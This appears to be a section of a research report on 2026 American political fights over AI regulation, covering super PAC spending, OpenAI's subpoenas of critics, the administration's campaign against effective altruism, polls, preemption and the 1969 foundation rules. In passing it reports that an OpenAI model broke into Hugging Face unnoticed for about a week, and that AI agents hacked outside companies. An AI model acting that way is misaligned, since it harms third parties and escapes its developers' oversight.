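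In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, but the winner held similar views. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who wanted AI safety rules as "far from silenced" after that day's primaries.

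Bores's loss doesn't prove that $8 million of attacks had more effect than $19 million of support. Lasher was already the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million behind him. Isolating the effect of the AI money would require polls from before and after the advertising, or a similar race without it. Bores might have lost by more without the $19 million, or by the same margin if neither side had spent anything.

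The effect on other politicians matters more and is harder to measure. White told public radio that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). If the message had worked, fewer politicians would have backed AI rules, but in the following months candidates in both parties called for stricter ones, including some Republicans who broke with Trump to do it. Others may have quietly stayed out, which is hard to detect because nobody keeps a record of bills that legislators decided not to write.

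Bores told Sledge that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue. Bores had lost and had reason to look for consolation, but the money did make the primary national news.

### The November results

Leading the Future became cautious after June. By 26 October the network had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in cash. AI and crypto donors had spent millions of dollars on the Illinois primaries in March and often lost, according to Fortune (2026). Sledge found that 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance experts told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

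Its largest bet in a contested race was the $4.8 million it spent supporting the Republican Darline Graham for South Carolina's Senate seat. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First overstated the result when it called the night a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Most of the Republicans whom either side had supported in close races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, and Democrats won control of Congress. Because voters rejected Republicans on both sides of the AI dispute, they were probably not choosing between the two sides' positions on regulation.

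Success rates are also weak evidence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how Fairshake could claim to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing campaigns. A super PAC can achieve almost any success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. Leading the Future also put most of its autumn money into safe seats.

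Competitive races are more informative, but there were few of them, and the candidates' party mattered a great deal. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve that news organisations had called by the morning after the election. Most of that money came from crypto. The results disprove the boast that industry money can decide any race it enters, and much of the threat to legislators depended on that boast. They do not show that the spending hurt the candidates it supported.

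### Why Greg Brockman stopped giving

In February 2026, the super PAC Leading the Future told The New York Times that the Brockmans would give it another $25 million that quarter, but the money never arrived. In June, Greg Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give more and felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. The public learned of this only on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

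Employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which states that the company has given nothing to super PACs and that no outside political group represents it. Brockman's message followed ten days later. Lovely (2026) credits the staff in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, and Guardrails Alliance claims that pressure from inside and outside the company changed Brockman's mind.

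That account fits Brockman's own words, except on timing. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance. But the press reported those gifts in July, a month after Brockman had told staff that he would stop, so they can't be the best explanation for his decision. Brockman said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending choices, and in June that it was a distraction at work. He didn't say that he had changed his views on AI policy.

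Leading the Future's reputation kept getting worse. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign staff asked their party's leaders to refuse its money (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). This backlash was against an industry donor, so safety funders are not the only ones vulnerable to it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI stayed out of super PACs, but a year earlier, in 2025, it had frightened several of its critics with subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with it, was suing to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company, and OpenAI had countersued. Its lawyers used the case to subpoena several nonprofits that had opposed the restructuring.

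Encode, a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53, was one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed in its legal fight with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening in August with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. SB 53 was still before the legislature at the time. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate people who supported the bill, and said that Musk did not fund Encode.

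Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to get involved by filing a brief on Musk's side. He said OpenAI had reason to ask who was funding the groups that joined in, and that subpoenas to third parties are ordinary in litigation.

Kwon's answer explains part of the demand. Encode did file the brief, and a company that suspects its opponent of secretly paying for allies may ask about it. Calvin accepted that a request limited to Encode's funding and its contacts with Musk might have been made in good faith. But Kwon's answer doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages to legislators about a bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

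A subpoena burdens a small group far more than the company that sends it. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group that received a similar demand, said the group later had trouble getting insurance because of the dispute. Legal fees add to the burden, and people may stop writing candidly to a group whose messages could end up in court.

The subpoenas had little effect on policy, since Newsom signed SB 53 that September with Encode still among its sponsors. OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding the groups, not Moskovitz or Tallinn, so it is hard to blame those two for the subpoenas. A group that can quickly show where its money comes from will still be better able to answer the next subpoena.

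### Who moved first

Donors on both sides say they are responding to the other side. When Anthropic made its first gift, it warned that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI regulation (WYSU, 2026). Public First began months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared politicians would stay silent if a rich and ruthless group might come after them.

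Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive, runs Chamber of Progress, the trade group that opposed SB 1047. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was instead a response to Anthropic's work on state laws. Without that work, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily".

The dates don't support Kovacevich's claim well in Anthropic's case. Its support for SB 1047 was lukewarm, and it endorsed SB 53 only in September 2025, after Leading the Future had launched. He has a better case if he means the safety movement as a whole. By August 2025, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act and California's Senate had unanimously passed SB 53, and Leading the Future then picked the RAISE Act's author as its one target.

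The industry began spending on elections before safety advocates did, but after those advocates had begun pushing for legislation. Leading the Future was therefore a countermobilisation, although part of it might have existed without any safety bills, since the crypto industry had built Fairshake with no safety donors to oppose.

### What another dollar buys

Once both sides are spending, a donor has to ask how much influence the next dollar adds. Economists often model such contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock popularized. If one side spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first side's share of the influence is *x* / (*x* + *y*).

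If each side has spent $10 million, each has half the influence, and another $1 million from one of them raises its share by about 2.5 percentage points. If each has spent $40 million, each still has half the influence, but another $1 million adds only about 0.6 points.

The other side may also respond. If it raises *r* dollars for every extra dollar spent against it, the gain per dollar becomes (*y* − *r* × *x*) / (*x* + *y*)². Between equal opponents, a 50-cent response halves the gain from an extra dollar, and a one-dollar response eliminates it. A smaller response is enough to eliminate the gain for the side that has spent more. With $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, a 42-cent response from Leading the Future would have eliminated the gain from an extra dollar for Bores.

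This model is crude. It would have given Bores's supporters 70% of the influence, yet he lost, partly because candidates don't start with equal chances and other donors were involved. But it correctly implies that the first few million dollars on the weaker side are worth much more to a donor than the nineteenth million in a single primary. The early money shows politicians that somebody will defend them, which was Eliosoff's reason for giving.

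Events in 2026 offer some evidence of how strongly each side responds to the other's spending. Public First Action said that it raised $20 million in ten days around the Bores primary, which it credited to anger at the industry's spending. Even if only half of that money came in reaction, Leading the Future's $8 million attack raised more for its opponents than it cost. Safety spending seems to have provoked a smaller response, at least this year. Leading the Future held back during the autumn while its opponents kept spending, and Brockman's $25 million never came.

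The restraint may not last. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, and a donor who wants to fund another candidate like Bores has to assume it will spend the money. Many of Anthropic's newly rich employees will be free to sell their shares in spring 2027, and if they give heavily to candidates, the industry's donors will have a new reason to give too.

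## Party politics, public opinion and federal policy

A president can damage an issue's prospects faster than super PACs, which target politicians one race at a time, by telling supporters that the issue belongs to the other party. For most of its first decade, AI safety interested researchers, a few donors and a small number of congressional staff, and neither party had a settled position on it. Then, in September 2026, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name. If Republican voters and legislators adopt that hostility, safety bills will be hard to pass in any Congress, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and a party rarely holds that many seats.

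### How an issue becomes partisan

Most policy never reaches party politics. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described how a small circle of officials, committees and interest groups can run a subject for years, as long as they agree on how to describe the problem, and change the rules gradually. Then a disaster, a scandal or a new way of describing the problem brings in party leaders, and policy can change abruptly. Gun policy in the United States followed this path. Gun control was largely a question of crime prevention until 1977, when activists took over the National Rifle Association's convention in Cincinnati and shifted the group's focus from hunting and marksmanship to fighting gun laws.

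Once party leaders are involved, the change usually goes like this:

1. Leaders signal. A president or another well-known politician takes a side, often by naming the people on the other one.
2. Partisans follow. Few voters have studied the issue, so they borrow the judgement of politicians they trust. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students supported a generous or a harsh welfare plan depending on which one their party supposedly favoured, and most believed they had judged the plan on its content.
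3. Compromise becomes costly. A legislator who sponsors a bill with the other party now has to defend it to primary voters at home.

One party's support for a cause can also turn the other party's voters against it. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage of climate change and found that Republicans became more sceptical as Democratic politicians spoke up for climate action. AI safety funders, whose staff and allies lean left, could similarly lose Republican voters even if no Republican leader attacks them.

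If AI safety had become a party issue by the end of 2026, Republican leaders would be sending much the same message, Republican voters would be moving away from Democrats on AI, and Republican legislators would be dropping their AI bills.

### What set off the September campaign

The administration had already been quarreling with safety advocates for a year. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. A month later, he claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps the groups that warn about AI.

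In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). Anthropic had refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models. Hegseth accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to bully the military. Forlini quotes this accusation alongside the September attacks, but it appears to date from the February dispute.

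The administration then briefly changed course. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that some officials took the hacking risk seriously, and the White House considered reviewing powerful models before their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, according to Platformer. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the White House plan allowed 90 days for a review, but that Trump weakened it after Sacks and industry leaders said this was far too long.

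Just before the September campaign, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned that AI developers were "gambling with our lives", and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, then called for slower development. Fortune (2026) noted that Coxon's warning drew attention from more than 100 million accounts on X, and argued that earlier resignations had less impact because the public was not yet angry about AI or data centres.

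Trump responded on Monday 14 September with a post calling fears about AI a "hoax". That day he also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a summit run by Sacks's podcast, *All-In*. Trump said on the call that "the robots will not be taking over". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

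The timing of the department's post suggests that something prompted it, although *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) calls it "seemingly unprompted". Michael had publicly dismissed Coxon's warning four days earlier, and the podcast's hosts had spent much of an episode describing the reaction to it as an orchestrated campaign.

The administration had good reason to attack a movement instead of the people calling for a slowdown. Those people included Musk and the head of OpenAI, who are awkward targets for a White House that wants America to lead in AI. Attacking effective altruism would offend few voters, and about 70% of the movement's members lean left, according to a survey that Forlini cites. An outside political adviser to Trump made the case against the movement in a memo that circulated in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump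 allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that the memo accuses effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" and names Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network.

The memo exaggerates Amodei's role in effective altruism. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started the movement in 2009, and Amodei says he is not a member. But the memo's claims have some basis in his ties to Open Philanthropy.

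Democrats have not rushed to defend effective altruism, which makes the attack less polarising than it might have been. Gyauch-Lewis, writing in the left-leaning *New Republic*, argues that Silicon Valley's rich embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy". When both parties dislike a movement, hostility to it is a weak sign of party identity.

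### What followed the words

The Trump administration's pro-AI campaign consisted mostly of posts. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described how the administration used memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Trump also announced that he would appoint a new AI czar. In *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, Gold (2026) saw this as an attempt to repair the industry's image.

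The harshest measures hit Anthropic, but they grew out of the February dispute. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off the company's models (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), and it planned to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A judge had ruled in August that the Pentagon's measures were "illegal and baseless" (PBS News, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

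Nonprofits came under pressure that month too, though the known targets were not AI safety groups. *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (Smith, 2026) reports that House Republicans asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate the funding of groups that oppose data centres, alleging links to the Chinese Communist Party. Earlier in September, senators had protested about reported Treasury plans to review the tax status of left-leaning organisations such as George Soros's Open Society Foundations. In their letter, they noted that federal law forbids senior officials to order tax audits of particular organisations (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Safety donors therefore had reason to worry about what might come next, but the campaign's direct harm to them in September was mainly to their reputation.

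### Funding links as the story

Conservative outlets supplied much of the campaign's detail by tracing grants. Most of the links they reported are real, but the links often do not support their conclusions.

The largest figures come from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group. The group claims that donors connected with effective altruism and Anthropic have spent $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion. Its press release went further, describing the spending as "$6 billion totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes" and the pledges as money for a fight to "manipulate American public opinion". The group does not explain how a malaria grant, for example, would do that.

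The report contradicts the press release, putting political giving at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Smith reported that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the network, has given away $7 billion since 2011 and is a major force in public health and animal welfare. The pledges cover all kinds of charitable giving, and most of the money has no announced recipient.

According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the Bull Moose Project, one of the accusers, itself shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. The New York Post's coverage of the report quoted the director of Build American AI without disclosing that the group is part of Leading the Future's network.

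A funding link can hurt conservatives who favour AI rules. Humans First, for example, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 the group brought supporters of Trump and left-wing activists together in New York. A month later it relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Some of Trump's allies suspected that the group was a front, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026).

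Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, who she said had not funded the Center for AI Safety for several years. Even if that is true, the centre still had other safety donors, including Tallinn's fund. Kremer's critics offered no evidence that a donor told her what to say. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed the Humans First letter asking that powerful models require government approval before release.

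The Bull Moose Project also accused the network of hiring Republican lobbyists to "provide them cover". Funders can therefore be accused of partisanship if they hire only people from the left, and of disguising it if they hire Republicans.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student publication, argues that effective altruists used the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and an open letter from AI employees as parts of a planned campaign. Several of its facts are right. Encode helped organise the letter and lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a supporter.

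Other claims fall apart on inspection:

- Wang writes that Anthropic "primarily" funds Public First, but the company had supplied less than a quarter of what the group had raised by the end of June.
- One of the letter's organisers had worked at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. That fund collapsed in 2022, two years before the organiser became a director there.
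- Wang presents Jay Obernolte's bill as part of the response to the break-in in July, but Obernolte had released a draft law on advanced AI in June.

The open letter is also poor evidence for a plot by one company's allies. More than 1,100 employees signed it, including people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and two nonprofits organising a letter cannot easily make hundreds of people at rival companies agree with it.

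The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) connects AI safety with an older conservative grievance, the removal of posts from social media. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who proposed ways for Facebook to limit the reach of Trump's posts in 2021 and later advised OpenAI on public participation. One person's career is weak evidence that the field of content moderation moved into AI safety. The foundation makes a stronger point when it says that investors in AI companies also support the organizations that evaluate them. Tallinn, for example, has backed both Anthropic and METR.

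Journalism grants drew similar attention. The Tarbell Center pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI in other newsrooms, and its donors include the Future of Life Institute, a safety group. Crozier and other Examiner reporters treated this as a way to buy coverage. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the center says donors have no editorial control, and NBC disclosed the funding when it published a fellow's work. This disclosure answers the charge of secrecy but doesn't show whether the grants led newsrooms to run more stories about catastrophe than they otherwise would have.

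### What the polls show

Pollsters had been asking about AI for years before the campaign, and Republicans were not the less worried party.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, November 2021 | 10,260 US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited? | 45% | 31% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | The same | 50% | 51% |
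| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 79% | 88% |

The wording in the table is shortened, and Pew's figures include independents who lean towards each party. Concern rose by 20 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans, so the parties had converged by 2025. Gallup found that large majorities of both parties wanted rules, with a gap of nine points between the parties.

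Sacks attributed this worry to "propaganda money". He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The same figures appear in Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025, which also put Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%. Funding from American safety donors can hardly explain why the Dutch are more doubtful than Americans.

After the campaign began, Forlini reported a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Forlini took this as a sign that concern about AI had grown despite the attacks. The poll does show that the fear was not a fringe view even after the campaign had called it a hoax. But Coxon's warning and several reports of AI agents hacking outside companies had also come out in the weeks before, and they could have raised concern by more than the campaign lowered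 it.

A single national figure can also hide a split between the parties. Suppose 45% of adults are Republicans or lean that way. A national figure of 63% could then mean that 63% of both Republicans and everyone else see the risk, or that 48% of Republicans and 75% of everyone else do. To find out whether Republicans followed Trump, a pollster would need to ask both parties the same question before and after mid-September, and again some months later, since voters take time to notice a signal.

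### Republicans who kept backing AI rules

Some Republicans still supported AI legislation after Trump's "hoax" post. Two days later, on 16 September, Republican representatives Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick joined seven Democrats, led by Don Beyer of Virginia, in publishing a letter that asked House leaders to "immediately take up" bills on AI oversight, security and transparency. The members complained that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

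Only three of more than two hundred Republicans signed the letter. They had probably agreed to sign before Trump posted, but they let it go out afterwards. Obernolte and one of the Democrats, Valerie Foushee, had also signed the 2023 letter to NIST, so their doubts about how the government funded safety research had not turned them against AI laws.

Other Republicans have backed stricter measures. Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Democrat Ted Lieu in July. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who joined Richard Blumenthal in 2025 to propose federal testing of advanced AI, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities alongside Bernie Sanders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These new allies do not all share the safety movement's fear of extinction, and are often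 more worried about children, jobs and the power of big tech companies.

Party signals sway voters most when they are consistent. On AI, Republicans hear from Trump that the danger is a hoax and from Bannon that the government should approve models before release. This division is probably the strongest protection AI safety has against becoming a Democratic cause, but it may not last. Basu reported that people inside AI companies fear that warning about catastrophe will come to mark someone as anti-Trump.

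The letter produced no quick result because the House left a day early for the midterms and did not return until after the election. Democrats then won control of Congress, but they will still need Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate and two-thirds of both chambers to override a Trump veto. The September campaign could therefore succeed without changing poll results if it makes it harder for a few Republican senators to vote for AI rules.

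### Federal preemption

The fight over preemption began well before the campaign, in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money, so states could have kept their laws by giving up the funds. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's musicians and children, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it.

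On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The total overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the ban was certain to lose. But the vote showed that many Republicans put their states' powers, or particular state laws, ahead of the industry's wish for a single set of rules. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed.

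Trump then acted on his own, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. Trump also asked for a proposed federal law to override them, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

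A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so by spring 2026 federal officials were also pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency, according to Platformer. In May, Platformer judged that public anger about data centres had made a moratorium on state AI laws even less likely to pass Congress. California's SB 53 remained in force that autumn, and New York continued preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Preemption still threatens state laws, but so far it has not cancelled the main gains of safety advocates in California and New York.

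Dislike of safety funders seems to have played a small part in starting the push to ban state AI laws. Companies had an obvious interest in avoiding fifty sets of rules, whoever wrote them, and their lobbyists would have gone to Congress even if there had been no safety donors. Politicians who objected to regulation in general also supported the ban. The only state law that Trump's order criticised by name was Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by algorithms and did not come from the safety movement.

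The donors may have had more influence on the order's timing and the effort behind it. Two months before the order, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan had accused safety groups of using California to write laws for the whole country, and Trump gave Sacks a role in drafting the federal proposal. Without SB 53 and the RAISE Act, officials would have had fewer examples of state laws aimed at the companies they most wanted to help. But those laws were what safety advocates intended to achieve, and some of the opposition would have followed any law they got passed.

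Safety funders also paid for some of the opposition to the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Groups worried about advanced AI lobbied against it alongside child-safety campaigners, musicians and state officials, and the coalition won. With Democrats about to take over Congress, a ban on state laws without federal rules to replace them has little chance. A bargain looks more likely, in which Congress passes safety rules and the states give up some of theirs. Its value to safety advocates would depend on whether the federal rules were stronger than the ones California and New York already have.

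## New legal limits on foundations after their policy campaigns

Besides using preemption to undo a campaign's gains, lawmakers can restrict the donors who paid for it. These limits usually bind every donor of the same legal type, including those who stayed out of politics. Congress restricted private foundations this way in 1969, and 29 states have restricted donors who want to help pay for running elections. A programme that places donor-funded lawyers in the offices of state attorneys general has so far faced only a congressional inquiry, but it closely resembles the AI fellowships in Washington.

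### The Ford Foundation's grants

McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, took over the Ford Foundation in 1966 and moved it towards civil rights and voter registration. Three of its projects made enemies in Congress:

- In 1967 Ford gave money to the Cleveland branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group, to register voters. The group worked in Black neighbourhoods while Carl Stokes was running to become the city's first Black mayor. Stokes won by 1,851 votes out of about 257,000, according to Philanthropy Daily.
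- In New York, Ford paid for an experiment that gave local boards power over schools in the Ocean Hill-Brownsville area of Brooklyn. It led to a teachers' strike and a bitter conflict between the union and Black residents.
- After the assassination of Senator Robert F. Kennedy in 1968, Ford gave eight of his former aides a total of $131,000 for up to a year of travel, or for anything else they wanted to do.

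The New York Times reported the Ford Foundation's grants to Kennedy's aides less than a week before the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, opened hearings on tax reform in February 1969. On the second day, John Rooney, a congressman from Brooklyn, testified that a rival had campaigned against him by handing out grants from a family foundation to churches and synagogues. Ford was not involved, but Rooney warned committee members that the same would probably happen in their districts.

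Bundy testified the next day. *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty* (Fishman, 2020) describes him as unyielding and condescending. He called the aides' grants educational and said Ford had never examined how a registration drive might affect any candidate's election. One committee member said he had arrived friendly to foundations and left thinking they had to be "brought down a peg". Bundy later blamed tiredness, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*.

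### What Congress changed

President Nixon signed the Tax Reform Act on 30 December 1969, after final votes of 381 to 2 in the House and 71 to 6 in the Senate. Thomas Troyer, a lawyer who had helped draft a 1965 Treasury report on foundations, traced the origin of each rule in Caplin & Drysdale's *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*.

| Rule for private foundations | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Penalty tax on any lobbying | Partly Ford's school grants in New York |
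| Limits on paying for voter registration | Ford's Cleveland grant |
| Conditions on grants to individuals for travel or study | Ford's grants to Kennedy's aides |
| Duty to track grants to groups that are not public charities | Careless handling of money by Ford's grantees in New York |
| No spending to influence a particular election | Rooney's testimony |
| Yearly payout, no business deals with insiders, limits on owning companies | The Treasury report |
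| 4% tax on investment income, smaller deduction for gifts of shares | General distrust of foundations |

Before 1969 any charity could lobby as long as this was not a "substantial part" of its activities, so a very large foundation could spend a lot on lobbying and still pass the test. The 1969 Act removed this allowance for private foundations but not for public charities, creating the near-ban on lobbying that AI safety foundations work under today. Congressional staff justified the restriction by describing foundations as "stewards of public trusts", whose donors can no longer treat the money as their own.

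A foundation may still pay for voter registration, but only through a nonpartisan organisation that works in at least five states and over more than one election. The foundation can't restrict the money to one place or one election, and no single foundation may provide more than a quarter of the organisation's support. The Cleveland grant, for one city and one mayoral race, would have broken most of these rules.

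The payout rule addressed a different complaint, that a donor could deduct a gift immediately while the foundation kept the money in a family company that paid no dividends, so charity might get nothing for years. The Treasury examined 213 large stakes that foundations held in businesses and found that about half had produced no income in the year it studied. The Act made foundations distribute all their income each year, or 6% of their investment assets if that was more. Congress later replaced this with a flat 5%, so a foundation with $1 billion in investment assets must now pay out about $50 million a year.

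The House bill set the tax on investment income at 7.5%, and the final bill lowered it to 4%. The rate is now 1.39%, according to the U.S. Code's *Excise tax based on investment income*. The Ways and Means Committee presented the tax partly as a fee for supervising foundations, but the revenue went into the general budget. Troyer sees no rational basis for the tax and attributes it largely to Congress's displeasure with foundations.

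### How much of the Act was Ford's fault

Lawmakers had worried since at least 1950 about families using foundations to keep control of companies and avoid tax, although popular accounts often present the Act as Congress's revenge on Bundy. Wright Patman, a populist Democrat from Texas, spent the 1960s publishing reports on such abuses, some of them inaccurate. The public was also angry about tax avoidance in general. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1970), 154 people with incomes of at least $200,000 paid no federal income tax in 1966. John D. Rockefeller III added to the anger by telling a congressional committee that he had not needed to pay any since 1961 and had voluntarily paid 5% to 10% of his income.

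Congress would therefore probably have passed the payout rule and the limits on owning companies even if Ford had never made the controversial grants. The limits on voter registration and on grants to individuals are much easier to blame on Ford. The lobbying ban is a mixed case because the old rule was vague and Fishman thinks many of the changes only clarified it.

Ford's contribution is hardest to judge for the investment tax and the smaller deduction for gifts of shares, neither of which the Treasury report had recommended. Bundy's testimony helped sour the committee's mood, but so did the many foundation witnesses who insisted that almost nothing was wrong. Troyer describes committee members growing more frustrated with each one.

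### What the Act cost other donors

Marx (2015), in *Has regulation of charitable foundations thrown the baby out*, compared foundations affected by the new rules with unaffected ones, before and after 1969. Donations and the creation of new foundations fell sharply. The rules seem to have deterred much abuse, but the higher cost of running a foundation could explain half of the fall in donations.

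Simon's *The regulation of American foundations* reports that, of the foundations still fairly large in 1995, donors had created 1,670 in the 1960s and only 983 in the 1970s, a fall of 41%. The number created rose to 3,082 in the 1980s, after Congress had begun to relax the rules. In 1984, for example, Congress restored the full deduction for gifts of shares in public companies.

Ford was responsible for little of that fall. Fishman and Simon both attribute most of it to the limits on owning companies and the smaller deduction for donated shares, because rich donors had usually endowed foundations with shares. The ownership limits came from the Treasury report. Ford was responsible for whatever part of the deduction change came from the anger it helped provoke, and for the expense of the rules its grants directly inspired.

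Part of the burden of those rules fell on small grantees. Simon reports that several foundations declined to fund certain new charities because they didn't want to track the money, although some could easily have done so. Black organisations also had reason to feel singled out. Whitney Young, who led the National Urban League, told senators that the rules were changing just as Black Americans were starting to benefit from foundation money.

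Historians disagree about whether the Act also made foundations timid. Stanley Katz of Princeton argued that large foundations became "ostentatiously careful" about political controversy. The conservative Capital Research Center's *Tax Reform 1969* (2018) calls this the consensus view but argues that the record is more complicated. Alan Pifer, who ran the Carnegie Corporation in 1969 and blamed Bundy's arrogance for much of the trouble, said in a later interview that he would find it hard to claim that foundations were still suffering from the Act. Fifty years later, Fishman considers the law a success for foundations because it gave them stable rules and restored much of their reputation.

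Foundations came close to facing much harsher limits. The Senate Finance Committee voted to end their tax exemption after forty years, but the full Senate removed that limit. House members had also considered barring foundations from any activity intended to influence a decision by any government body. That rule would have outlawed much of the policy work that AI safety foundations now fund.

### Private money for the 2020 elections

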